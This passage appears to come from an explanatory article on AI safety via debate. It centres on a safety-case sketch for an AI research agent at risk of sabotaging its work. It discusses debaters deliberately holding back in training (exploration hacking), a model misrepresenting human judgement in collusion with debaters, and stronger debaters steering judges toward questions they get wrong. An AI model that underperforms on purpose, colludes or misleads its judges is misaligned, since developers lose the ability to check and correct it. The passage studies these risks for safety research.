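The safety-case sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and focuses on the risk that the agent sabotages the work.

Training must first bring the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy. If training levels off, that shows at most a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy don't help. The debaters might also be holding back on purpose, which is called exploration hacking. One test is to freeze the proposer and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, it probably didn't depend on the critic holding back. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

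The judge's systematic errors must also be small. The sketch allows for random errors, which should average out over training. In practice a model would imitate human judges, so a developer has to bound both the judges' errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Trial debates on questions with known answers would provide some evidence about the judges' errors. The model might also misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

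Even then, the result only limits how often the agent is wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore keep training it during use and confine it to settings where a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would take about five bad actions in a thousand. They assume that each could be as harmful as possible, so the setting is safe only if serious sabotage would require considerably more than five bad actions. They judged in 2025 that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques then available. The 2026 protocols improve the part about obfuscated arguments but keep the same assumptions about the judge.

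### Judges and much stronger debaters

The theorems compare the two debaters' computing power but don't limit how far both may exceed the judge's, as long as the judge still answers the final questions correctly. The dispute over whether debate can work with vastly superhuman systems is largely about whether a judge could answer those questions correctly.

Supporters can point out that the final questions are narrow, so a judge who could never evaluate a large program can still look up a version number. An equally strong opponent can warn the judge about a misleading question, and a developer can restrict debates to subjects where people have few known biases.

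However, a stronger debater is better at finding the rare questions on which the judge fails. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. The opposing debater offers limited protection, because it also gains from misleading the judge. Lechner and colleagues add that an AI system's advantage may come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the world that people haven't. If so, breaking an argument into smaller pieces may still leave final questions that the judge doesn't know enough to answer.

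The proofs can't resolve this disagreement, because they take the judge's accuracy as given. An experiment could address it by keeping the judge fixed, training successively stronger pairs of debaters, and measuring the judge's error rate on the final questions each pair produces. A rising error rate would mean the central assumption holds less well as models improve. In their own argument, Buhl and colleagues assume a system that is only slightly superhuman.
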